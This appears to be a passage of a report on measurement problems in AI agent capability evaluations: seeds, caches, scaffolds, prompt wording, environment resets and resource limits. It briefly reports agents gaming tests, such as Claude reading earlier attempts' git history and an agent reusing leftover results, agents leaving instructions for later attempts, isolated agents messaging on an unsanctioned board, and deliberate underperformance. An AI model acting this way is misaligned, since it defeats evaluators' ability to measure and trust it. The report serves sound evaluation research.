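Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE solve problems. The experiment does not rule out other causes, such as the model getting stuck in repetitive loops under greedy decoding. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that Gemini 3 may loop at temperatures below 1.0. The other two models' results changed much less. Devstral-2's suggested temperature of 0.2 is already close to greedy decoding, so switching was a smaller change for it.

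### Why accidental noise is a poor substitute for chosen randomness

Even when attempts at temperature zero vary, they aren't an ordinary random sample, because rounding errors don't choose tokens according to the model's probabilities. They can only swap tokens whose scores are close. In the two-token example, the less likely token has a 12% chance at temperature 1, but at temperature zero it would never be chosen, because a rounding error in the last digits can't close the gap of 2 between the scores.

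Even when rounding noise varies the answer, it doesn't pick near-tied options in proportion to their probabilities. "Queens" and "New York City" must have had close scores for rounding to swap them, so sampling at temperature 1 would have picked both fairly often. Rounding noise produced one of them 992 times and the other eight times. Those frequencies reflect the server's load during the experiment and could have been different under another load.

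The noise can also make attempts depend on each other. At temperature zero, attempts that run with the same batch sizes at every step will usually produce the same text. If testers run 60 attempts one at a time on an otherwise idle machine, the batch size is always one, and they may get one attempt and 59 copies if the tools also return the same output each time. The same protocol on a busy public service might produce dozens of different trajectories. The effective number of attempts could then be anywhere from one to 60, and users of a hosted service usually have no record of the load to help them estimate it.

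This variation can also disappear without any change to the prompt or the temperature. SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program for running models, both have a deterministic mode. If an engineer turns it on to make results easier to reproduce, attempts that used to vary may become exact copies. Sampling at a temperature above zero avoids this, as long as each attempt gets its own random numbers.

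### Seeds that repeat the same random choices

Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a single number, the seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. If two attempts have the same prompt, scores and seed, the program picks the same tokens in both, even at temperature 1. In an example from Cohere's *Predictable outputs*, two requests to a hosted model to "say a random word" with the seed 45 both return "onomatopoeia".

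Testers can reuse a seed without meaning to, because some software sets one by default. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the seed defaults to 0 in V1, the current version of its engine, and results stay consistent between runs of the program even above temperature zero. The older V0 had no fixed seed by default, and vLLM told users to expect different results from each run. A protocol that produced new attempts under V0 could therefore start producing copies after an upgrade to V1.

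V1 doesn't let users leave the seed unset because, when several processes share the work of running one model, some features need all of them to draw the same token. One such feature is speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and then checking the guesses.

How much copying this causes depends on how testers organise their attempts. Within one run of vLLM, the random number generator moves on to new numbers, so later attempts can differ from earlier ones. But if testers run ten batches of six attempts and restart the program with the default seed before each batch, the sixty attempts could, in the worst case, be ten copies of the same six. If all of them fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is then 39%, not the 4.9% that sixty independent failures would give. Starting sixty separate servers for one attempt each could be even worse, because every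 server would begin with the same random numbers.

In practice, copies may be less exact than this. vLLM doesn't guarantee reproducible results by default, because rounding and request scheduling can still vary. In their note on the new default, vLLM's developers say only that the first few outputs can match between runs, and that full consistency needs further settings. Testers could therefore get attempts that begin identically and diverge later.

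SGLang's deterministic mode can make repeated attempts identical. It uses seed 42 unless the user chooses another, and SGLang's documentation gives the example of a request for a joke at temperature 0.8 that always returns the same response. Sixty such requests would return the same joke sixty times, even though the logged temperature would be fairly high.

Fixed seeds help testers replay an attempt or find a fault in the scaffold. Testers can keep that benefit by giving each attempt a different seed and recording it. The attempts then use separate random numbers, and someone else can still reproduce them if the deterministic settings are on. In vLLM, this reproducibility is guaranteed only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

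### Stored answers and stored computation

A response cache saves a model's answer and returns it when an identical request arrives later, without running the model again. This saves money and helps during development, for example when testers change the scoring program and want to rescore the same answers. But when testers repeat a request to get new attempts, the cache can return copies of an earlier answer instead.

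A cache may give a later attempt the answer from an earlier one, depending on the cache key, which is the information the program compares to decide if two requests are the same. Inspect, UK AISI's framework for running evaluations, has a response cache that testers can switch on. UK AISI's *Caching* explains that the cache key includes the model name, message history, sampling settings, tools and repetition number, which Inspect calls the "epoch", so the second attempt doesn't receive the first one's answer. If testers change a setting to remove the epoch from the key, identical requests from different attempts will share an answer.

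The repetition number stops attempts within a series from reusing each other's answers, but it doesn't stop a later series from reusing them. Inspect keeps stored answers for a week by default. Suppose testers run thirty single-answer attempts on Monday with the cache on, then run the same evaluation again on Tuesday. Each Tuesday attempt has the same key as the Monday attempt with the same number, so it returns a copy of Monday's answer. If all the attempts fail, the testers have thirty failures and thirty copies of them, and the upper limit is 9.5%, not the 4.9% they would calculate from sixty. They can avoid this by clearing the cache or by adding a label for the new series to the key.

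The cache in NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator works differently. According to NVIDIA's *Caching*, it looks up stored responses by a hash of the request data, a string of characters that is the same whenever the data is the same. The example in the documentation contains the messages, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, but no repetition number. If testers turn on reuse of stored responses and send the same question 60 times in a row, the model answers once and the cache supplies the other 59 answers. The temperature doesn't affect those 59, because the model doesn't run again. Including a different seed in each request would change the hash and prevent this.

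With an agent, a cache may copy only the first part of an attempt. The first request contains the same instructions and task in every attempt, so the cache returns the same first action. The scaffold carries out that action and adds the tool's output to the next request. If the output is also the same, the cache returns the same second action, and this can continue to the end of the attempt. If the output contains something new, such as the current time, the request no longer matches and the model runs again, so the attempts may differ from that point on.

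Prompt caching stores the computation for the beginning of a prompt, so that model providers don't have to repeat it for every request. Unlike a cache of saved answers, it still has the model generate a new answer each time. Inspect reports cached input tokens and generated output tokens separately. In one example from its documentation, 11,442 of 13,684 tokens came from the provider's prompt cache, while the model generated 509 tokens of output. A large number of cached input tokens therefore doesn't show that attempts are copies.

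Prompt caching can make results vary slightly at temperature zero, because reusing stored computation may change how the software groups its additions. LMSYS lists SGLang's prompt cache, called the radix cache, among the reasons greedy answers vary. A response cache, by contrast, removes variation.

### Which models let testers set the temperature?

Many recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, don't let users choose a temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the setting unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so their users can't set a temperature.

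According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 rejects any request with a non-default temperature, as Opus 4.7 did. The rule also covers top_p and top_k, two settings that limit sampling to the more likely tokens.

Users can set the temperature for Google's Gemini 3, although Google strongly recommends leaving it at 1.0. Two later Google models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature setting, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. Testers have the most control over models they run themselves with software such as vLLM or SGLang. They can also control some hosted models, such as Cohere's Command A+, which accepts both a temperature and a seed.

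A setting that the service ignores is worse for evaluation records than one it rejects. When a service rejects a setting, testers learn immediately that their protocol doesn't work, but when it ignores one, the logs may show "temperature 0" for attempts that the provider sampled at its own default. Whether a setting is ignored can also depend on the route a request takes. OpenRouter passes requests on to many providers, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* explains that it ignores a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5. Testers should therefore confirm which settings the model actually used before describing a series as greedy or sampled.

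When the provider fixes the temperature, testers can't switch to greedy decoding by mistake, but they also can't raise the temperature to get more varied attempts. Any extra variation has to come from another part of the protocol, such as the prompt or the scaffold.

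## What do attempts share when they use the same prompt and scaffold?

Changing the random seed between attempts doesn't change the prompt or scaffold they share. If either makes the task impossible, every attempt fails, however much their trajectories differ.

### What the scaffold fixes before the model starts

The scaffold first sends the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, and then the task. In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) gave six models the same 24 small file-handling tasks with three styles of instructions. The shortest style was two lines long, the middle one added a four-step procedure and a list of permitted files, and the longest set out six stages. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 95.8% of the tasks with the shortest instructions and 58.3% with the middle ones, where all ten failures were answers in the wrong format. A small Qwen model, by contrast,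 failed all 24 tasks with the shortest instructions and solved 14 with the middle ones, so testers who used only the shortest would have seen only failures. Cho ran each combination only once, but a difference between 0 and 14 out of 24 is too large to be chance.

A refusal or deliberate underperformance set off by the shared prompt would also fail every attempt alike.

Some scaffolds give the model worked examples. If the examples all use a method that doesn't work on the task, the model may use it and fail on every attempt. Flawed examples can also raise scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) cites a finding that one scaffold supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, uses examples that overlap with the benchmark's test tasks.

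The scaffold also determines which tools the agent has and what they allow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared three scaffolds for coding agents. One of them, mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds. Agents can avoid this limit by running slow commands in the background, but an agent that never does so will fail every task that needs a two-minute command. The other two scaffolds, Pi and OpenCode, gave agents a different copy of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, from the one the scoring program used. In 13 of 5,778 runs, an agent rebuilt a software component with its own copy, the scoring program then crashed, and the run counted as a failure. This was rare overall, but the same fault could recur in every attempt at a task that requires such a rebuild.

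The format for calling tools matters because the agent uses it at every step. Suppose a model has the skill to solve a task every time, but the scaffold can't parse one in ten of its tool calls. If the scaffold ends the attempt at the first unparseable call, an attempt that needs 50 calls succeeds with probability 0.9^50, or 0.5%, and there is a 73% chance that sixty attempts all fail. If the scaffold instead returns an error message and lets the model try again, the same mistakes add only five or six calls on average.

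A budget limits the steps, tokens or time in an attempt. If the shortest workable attack takes 120 tool calls and the scaffold allows 100, no attempt can succeed. Results also depend on how the scaffold handles attempts that reach the limit. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and scored whatever code the agent had written by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 runs and still passed in 65 of them. By contrast, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 computed the right answer but failed because its 45 minutes ran out before the scaffold collected it.

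Long attempts can outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Many scaffolds then drop or summarise the older history. If an agent finds a password at step 10 and the summary leaves it out, the agent can't use it at step 80. A rule that discards this kind of detail will do so in every attempt. Bjarnason and colleagues don't measure this effect, because both of their scaffolds keep the full history.

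### How far scores move when the scaffold changes

In the coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent but 34.9% in R2E-Gym, while repeated runs within each scaffold had standard deviations of only 1.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Even the best R2E-Gym run, at 37.0%, was well below the worst nano-agent run, at 61.8%. More runs in R2E-Gym would have made the 34.9% estimate more precise, but could not have shown that the model does far better in nano-agent.

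Retrying recovered part of the loss. Five attempts raised the share of tasks solved in R2E-Gym to about 60%, so for many tasks the scaffold had made success less likely but not impossible. Five attempts in nano-agent, at a slightly higher temperature, solved 76.2%.

The experiment did not isolate the cause of the gap, because R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per attempt, nano-agent allowed 500, and the two scaffolds also differ in other ways. Qwen3-32B did better in R2E-Gym, so neither scaffold is worse for every model.

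Nadgir and colleagues found even larger gaps on CORE-Bench v1.1, where an agent has to rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and report a particular result. They tested three models on its 39 tasks, running each model in three scaffolds. The developers' own scaffolds were Codex CLI for GPT-5.4 and Claude Code for the two Claude models.

| Model | Developer's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
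|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |

CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 and the best for Opus 4.6. Some scores in the table come from different reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4 used the same setting in Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.6 used the same setting in OpenCode and CORE-Agent. CORE-Agent also allowed five hours per task, compared with 45 minutes in the other scaffolds. The extra time may have helped Opus 4.6, but it can't explain GPT-5.4's low score.

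The scaffold changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 read its answer from an image of a figure in 56% of cases with CORE-Agent and 1% with Codex CLI. Agents that turned to an image after giving up on the original code were right only about half the time, and Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy to these failures.

A model can also get the same score with two scaffolds while failing different tasks. Opus 4.5 failed seven tasks in OpenCode and seven in CORE-Agent, but only one task was in both sets. Chance probably explains some of the difference, because each score comes from one run per task.

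Even updating a scaffold can create a different test condition. GPT-5.1 scored about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex CLI than in version 0.130.0, where it ran only about two-thirds as many commands. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports similar shifts in public SWE-bench results, where three submissions that used the same scaffold and model on different dates solved 198, 277 and 314 of 500 tasks.

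That was an extreme case. The median gap between best and worst was 5.4 points for repeat submissions of the same model-scaffold pair and 15.6 points for one model across different scaffolds. Different teams made these submissions and put in different amounts of effort, so the scaffold is not the only possible cause.

Changing the scaffold doesn't always matter this much. Dan and colleagues ran three openly available models on 642 coding tasks in mini-swe-agent, Pi and OpenCode. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help. But on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, while Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45 and Inkling between 21 and 32.

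Token use differed more between scaffolds than accuracy did. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, so a token budget that is ample in one scaffold could be too small in another.

Testers can't use these results to predict how much a scaffold will affect a new model or task, because the effect was negligible for GLM-5.3 but more than 40 points for GPT-5.4. Dan and colleagues also found the smallest effects where scores were near perfect, which is far from the situation in a dangerous-capability test where every attempt fails.

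### What happens when only the wording changes

Rewording a prompt is a smaller change than replacing a scaffold, but it can still change an agent's behaviour a great deal. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested small models as agents in public-service scenarios without a set goal. In an education scenario, one model stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt. With two rewordings that kept the meaning, it did so in 0% and 100% of runs, with ten runs each. If a behaviour never appears in ten runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 26%. That limit is correct for the wording tested, but it is far below the 60% found with the original. However, each model's broad type of outcome stayed the same under every rewording.

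Wording also matters in larger experiments. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) made about 11,150 variants of 1,530 questions and gave them to agents built on ten models. Using paraphrases or synonyms changed the agents' answers 19.7 percentage points more often than changing the order or formatting or adding distractions. Ordinary variation between runs should affect both groups about equally, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. However, a changed answer isn't necessarily worse, and the difference was only 11.1 points for models outside the Qwen family.

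In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models five paraphrases of each task on two agent benchmarks. Sensitivity to wording varied substantially between models, and the latest ones had generally improved only modestly. Most models coped better with deliberately introduced tool failures than with paraphrased instructions.

*PentestEval* (2025), by contrast, found that paraphrasing its prompts left the main conclusions unchanged. This security benchmark breaks penetration testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, into separate stages. Some scores did change, including one for GPT-3.5-Turbo that fell from 0.41 to 0.25. The paraphrase test covered three older models and only one paraphrase per prompt, so it could easily have missed a wording that mattered more.

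Average scores over many questions can change very little when the prompt changes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report on an NVIDIA model, measured how three models' average scores on three sets of questions varied between prompts, and found standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.9 percentage points. These models were answering questions rather than acting as agents, and the report notes that small edits can change individual answers. If some answers improve while others get worse, the average hardly moves. A dangerous-capability test often concerns a single task, so if the prompt's wording lowers performance on that task, there are no gains on other tasks to offset it.

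### Fair comparison and upper limits

One objection to varying the prompt or scaffold is that a fair comparison between models needs a fixed protocol. If one model runs in a scaffold tuned for months and another in a basic one, the difference in their scores may come from the scaffolds rather than the models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) therefore describes a "locked-harness" protocol, in which every model runs in the same scaffold.

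The same paper reports figures from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, that partly support this objection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a scaffold called SWE-Agent and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Claude led by 22 points in both, so either scaffold would have given the same comparison. But testers who used only the general-purpose scaffold would have recorded half of Claude's SWE-Agent score and about a quarter of GPT-5's.

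A scaffold that lowers every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it affects claims about what a model can't do. For a safety argument, testers want to set an upper bound on what a determined user could get from the model, and that user can choose the scaffold that works best.

Using one scaffold can also make the comparison itself unreliable if it suits some models better than others. In Codex CLI and Claude Code, GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on CORE-Bench, while in CORE-Agent it scored 49 points lower. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed this problem across 22 benchmarks. They measure reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the measured differences between models would persist with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. If testers could add tasks to one benchmark without limit, the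 reliability of its ranking of models would approach

highest possible reliability = M / (M + I/s)

Here M is the variance from lasting differences between models, I is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, the ceiling is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. The formula leaves out the number of tasks because adding tasks can't show how a model would perform in an untested scaffold. On one benchmark of web tasks, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

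Across nine benchmarks, rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of the underlying models (0.148 to 0.841). On every benchmark, absolute scores, which matter when testers compare a model with a capability threshold, were substantially less reliable than rankings.

The CORE-Bench results suggest how much a user could gain by choosing the scaffold. GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent, but it solved every task in at least one of the scaffolds it was tested in. Part of that gain comes from having several attempts at each task, since Nadgir and colleagues picked the best scaffold after seeing the results. To compare models, testers can run them all under one common protocol. They can then make further attempts with other prompts and scaffolds to look for successes that the common protocol missed.

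## How do reused environments and fixed tool outputs link attempts?

An agent's environment is the machines, files, accounts and services it can reach through its tools. If one attempt changes the environment and nobody reverses the change, later attempts start from a different state, which is a form of carry-over. Testers can prevent this by restoring the environment before every attempt, but then every attempt starts with the same files, may get the same tool outputs, and runs into the same limits.

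### What one attempt can leave for the next

Leftover files are the simplest way one attempt can affect another. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark where agents carry out AI research, one agent couldn't generate the synthetic data it needed, so it searched the file system, found five directories from earlier runs, and used their results instead of computing its own. The researchers discovered this while setting up the benchmark and fixed it before the final runs.

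If a project uses git, a program that keeps a history of saved versions, an agent may still be able to find an earlier attempt's solution after it has been deleted from the working files. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history from previous attempts. Anthropic doesn't say how much this raised scores, but the effect could be large. Suppose an agent solves a task from a fresh start in 5% of attempts, and every attempt after the first success copies the solution. Twenty independent attempts would average one success, but this series would average nearly eight, so testers would on average estimate a success rate of 39%.

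The chance that all twenty attempts fail stays at 36%, because there is nothing to copy until one attempt succeeds. Copied solutions therefore inflate success rates but don't weaken the evidence from an unbroken series of failures.

Carry-over that makes later attempts fail is more dangerous when the claim is that a model can't do a task. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent's performance, and advises testers to start each attempt from a clean environment. If a shared disk fills up after five attempts and no later attempt can succeed, only five of twenty failures were real tries. The 95% upper limit on the success rate from a fresh start is then 45%, not the 14% that twenty independent failures would give.

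Changes to a database or account can make later attempts harder or easier. In a test on a shop's website, one attempt might cancel the order that the next attempt has to find. An attempt that changes a password might lock later attempts out, or let them in if it also leaves the new password in a file. A search tool that saves and reuses the results of each query can also link attempts. If the first attempt searches while a site is down, later attempts that send the same query may get the same empty result. Unlike with a cache of model responses, the model still runs afresh each time, but it works from the same bad information.

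Testers usually can't reset live websites. AISI gives its agents open internet access in some cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it, but this access also lets one attempt affect another. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) cites an AISI incident report in which one agent left instructions and files that agents in later attempts found and used. Agents running at the same time can also communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR investigation, found that supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board.

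Parallel attempts can also damage one another by accident. An agent in *ResearchGym* tried to clean up a confusing environment with a command that stopped every Python program on the machine, including the agent itself. If several attempts had been running on that machine, the command could have ended all of them.

### Why restoring the starting state may not be enough

A reset can fail if an earlier attempt still has work in progress. Casheekar and Tangirala demonstrated this by replaying fixed lists of tool calls without a model, so any difference in the results had to come from the setup. In each pair of attempts, attempt A sent a local service a request to save a value. Attempt B then began with fresh task files and set the service to its own starting value. B counted as a success if the service still held that value at scoring.

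When the service carried out A's request immediately, B's setup overwrote the result and B succeeded in all 50 pairs. When the service carried it out 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds later, A's value replaced B's and B failed in all 150 pairs.

The failures disappeared when each attempt had its own storage within the service. They also disappeared when the researchers waited for A's request to finish, then restored and checked B's starting value before B began. Running B before A removed them too, which suggests checking whether results change with the order of the attempts. If they do, something may be passing between them. The researchers chose the delays and made the attempts share a service, so the experiment shows how carry-over can happen but not how often it does.

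The same kind of delay can make a successful attempt look like a failure. In another part of the experiment, scoring each attempt as soon as it stopped gave 50 successes out of 200, while waiting for the pending requests to finish gave 200 out of 200. If an attack takes effect a minute after the agent stops, testers who always score immediately will record a failure however often the attack works.

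Published protocols often lack the details readers need to rule out these problems. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed public documents for ten agent evaluations. Eight explicitly described how they reset the environment or deliberately kept it. None fully explained what happened to unfinished operations, although the question didn't apply to two. Only three gave explicit evidence for counting runs separately. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, explicitly described its reset but gave only partial evidence that its runs were separate. One reviewer did all the coding from public sources, so some evaluations may have safeguards the review missed.

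A trajectory may show that an agent requested an operation but not whether the operation finished. Casheekar and Tangirala therefore propose a separate record of everything that might outlast an attempt. For each item, testers would note which action started it, whether it has finished, and how it could affect another attempt.

If testers can't remove a link between attempts, they can treat the linked attempts as one unit. Suppose they run sixty attempts in six sessions of ten, with a full reset between sessions but not within them. If every attempt fails, they have six independent failed sessions. The 95% upper limit on the chance that a session of ten attempts produces at least one success is then 39%. This per-session chance can be more realistic than a per-attempt chance, since a real attacker also keeps files and notes between attempts.

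### What a reset restores

According to *AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents on reasoning tasks, results can depend on the order of the tasks if there is no explicit reset. It lists several ways to carry one out, including restoring a snapshot (a saved copy) of the file system, clearing temporary directories and restarting services. Each method covers only part of what an agent can change:

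| Reset | What it undoes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a snapshot of the files | Changes to files on that machine | Running programs, data on other machines |
| Restarting services | Data held only in the services' memory | Data that the services saved to disk |
| Restoring a database | Changed, added or deleted records | Files, saved search results, copies held elsewhere |
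| Starting a new virtual machine | All changes inside the old machine | Changes to outside accounts, shared services and websites |

*LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate older business software, uses the last method. Every run starts in a new Windows virtual machine made from the same base image, and the testers discard all changes to it after scoring. This prevents files left on the machine in one run from affecting the next. If an agent can use an outside account, testers would have to reset that account separately.

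Frequent resets of a large environment can be expensive. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. The files for four of the sites took up about 424 GB. The researchers gave parallel attempts separate copies of the sites so that their outcomes would be independent, which required renting eight servers at about $58 a day including storage. They describe restoring the sites before each comparison condition, not before every attempt, so a change made during one task could remain on a site when an agent starts another.

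### One snapshot, many attempts

Even a perfect reset gives every attempt the same starting point, so a misleading file name or a broken program in the snapshot appears in every attempt.

Details that testers never chose can influence what an agent does. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether agents would choose Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, when the prompt didn't name a provider. The test ran under the user name "azureuser", which appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, but the testers couldn't tell whether it would have done so without the hint, and more runs under the same user name wouldn't have helped them find out.

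Microsoft also gave four models the same prompts on Linux and Windows. Several of them chose .NET, a Microsoft programming platform, on Windows, and Python or Node.js on Linux. Directory names such as "test" or "poc" (short for "proof of concept") led agents to leave out security features. These observations come from one company's tests, and it did not report success rates, but they show how a fixed environment can push every attempt towards the same approach.

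*WorkWorlds* (2026) measured how the environment affects scores by running the same eight tasks in a simulated company, using either material that existed there before the tasks or material that experts had selected for them. The pass rate was 68.0% with the existing material and 76.7% with the selected material. Agents that found the evidence they needed did almost equally well with both, so the difference came mainly from how easy the evidence was to find. Even switching between two experts' versions of the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 percentage points. Eight tasks are too few to say how large such effects usually are.

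Faults in the setup also recur across attempts. *PBT-Bench* (2026) has agents write tests for software. The program that prepared its tasks sometimes left backup files that agents could read, and agents opened them in 383 of 4,800 runs. The researchers corrected the program and repeated 672 runs, including all three runs of any combination of model, mode and problem in which an agent had opened a backup. The correction had no detectable effect on the agents' scores. Searching the logs was enough to find this fault, but a fault that blocks the correct solution is harder to notice because the resulting failures look like ordinary ones.

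Random layouts can become fixed as well. Suppose a setup program puts an essential file in one of ten folders at random, and the agent only ever looks in three of them. If the testers run the program once and start all sixty attempts from a saved snapshot, there is a 70% chance that the file is in a folder the agent never checks and every attempt fails. If they run the program again before each attempt, the same agent has about a one in two billion chance of failing all sixty for this reason.

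### Tools that always give the same answer

Testers often replace a live service with recorded or simulated responses, which are cheaper, safer and easier to repeat. A recorded tool returns saved output, while a simulated tool runs a program that imitates the real service. Either can repeat a mistake in every attempt. If someone recorded a network scan while a server was down, every agent that requests the scan will get results that omit the server. A recording may also lack a response to a command that nobody tried while making it, so an agent with an unusual but workable plan gets an error message every time.

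The score usually doesn't show whether the environment caused a failure. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks check the final state of the environment, which shows only whether the agent reached the goal. To find the cause, testers have to compare the tool outputs in the trajectories with what the real service would have returned.

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with very little uncontrolled variation. Its 33 tasks run on a virtual clock and require agents to handle items such as temporary download links, which expire after a set time and stop working if the agent alters them. In one example, three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that leaves the 10-second link until last reaches it after 16 seconds, when it has already expired.

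A single seed sets the order of the items, their contents and small variations in timing, so the same template and seed always produce the same task. Every model also ran at temperature zero. The paper reports that 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs were perfectly deterministic across repeated runs.

If this means only that the outcomes agreed, it doesn't show that the attempts followed the same trajectory. Three independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, have the same outcome 86% of the time, nearly always because all three fail. Several models in the study scored at or near zero, and a model that can't do a task will fail every attempt even if the clock and seeds vary. Testers would need to compare the trajectories to measure how much the attempts repeat each other.

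The other 13.4% of pairs were concentrated in a few tasks where timing matters. Wang and colleagues attribute the variation to the agents' own strategies, because the clock and the scoring program were fixed. But some other conditions were not fixed. Many of the models ran on hosted services, where answers at temperature zero can change with the server's load, and every attempt had a limit of 600 seconds in real time.

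### Limits that stop every attempt

A memory limit can stop an agent before it reaches the difficult part of a task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured how much such limits matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out from a command line. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tested six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It reports these results for three of them:

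| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Between the strict setting and three times the recommended amount, errors fell sharply but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra resources let the agent use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages or running tests that need a lot of memory.

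One task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), shows how this happens. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of Python packages. If the memory limit is tight, the machine runs out of memory during installation, before the AI model has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

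Suppose an agent starts with the large installation in 98% of attempts and writes its own code in the other 2%, and that both approaches work if there is enough memory. Under the tight limit, it succeeds in 2% of attempts and has a 30% chance of failing sixty times in a row. With more memory it would succeed every time.

The 6-point gap is an average over the whole benchmark, so it is a poor guide to how much a limit matters for any one task. Many tasks need few resources, and their scores barely change. In a second experiment, on 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times as much memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

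In its guidance on clean environments, Anthropic says attempts are not independent if they fail because of the same limit, such as too little memory. But if each attempt has its own fixed memory allowance, the allowance is only a shared condition, and the zero-success formula still holds under that condition. If simultaneous attempts share one pool of memory, an attempt that uses a lot of it can crash the others. Because of this carry-over, the formula may give an upper limit on the success rate that is too low for an attempt running alone.

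Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the service that runs the model responds more slowly when it is busy. It hasn't measured this formally. Slow responses could cause time-limited attempts to fail together if testers run them during the same busy hour, so Anthropic recommends running coding evaluations at several times of day and on several days.

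### Which fixed features belong to the task?

Some features should be the same in every attempt because they are part of what makes the real task difficult. For example, a download link that expires after ten seconds does so for everyone. *CONTRACTBENCH* also imitates known faults in real agent software. In one case, a tool accepts at most 200 characters, but part of the link the agent has to pass on is 256 characters long. An agent that pastes in the link fails every time, while one that stores the link and passes on a short reference can succeed. If the testers want to know how agents perform with such software, these repeated failures are a fair result.

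Other features are fixed only because of how the testers built the environment. Testers can identify these by asking whether someone attempting the real task would be stuck with the same feature. In a cyber test, for example, a real attacker can't choose the target's operating system or defences, but can choose which machine to attack from. A failure caused by the target's firewall is therefore evidence about the task, while one caused by too little memory on the agent's own machine is not. The target can also contain features the testers didn't intend, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's hardest simulation.

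The answer also depends on what the test is for. Microsoft advises testers to match the operating system to the one their users have. Testing only on Windows makes sense for a company whose developers all use it, but if the test is meant to show what a model can do for any user, it may miss successes that would occur on Linux.

Testers keep environments fixed because a common snapshot, like a common scaffold, makes comparisons between models fairer and surprising results easier to investigate. Microsoft recommends fixing software versions, using neutral path names and keeping a written record of the environment for every result. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual clock leaves out the delays and irregular behaviour of real networks, and they recommend checking results under real-time conditions before relying on them in practice.

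As with sampling, testers can have both variety and reproducibility if they build each environment from a different recorded seed. They have to check that every version is solvable, because otherwise a faulty layout would count as a failure by the model. For *CONTRACTBENCH*, Wang and colleagues wrote a reference solution to each of the 33 tasks and ran it with ten different seeds, and all 330 runs succeeded.

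## Why do agents often start down the same path?

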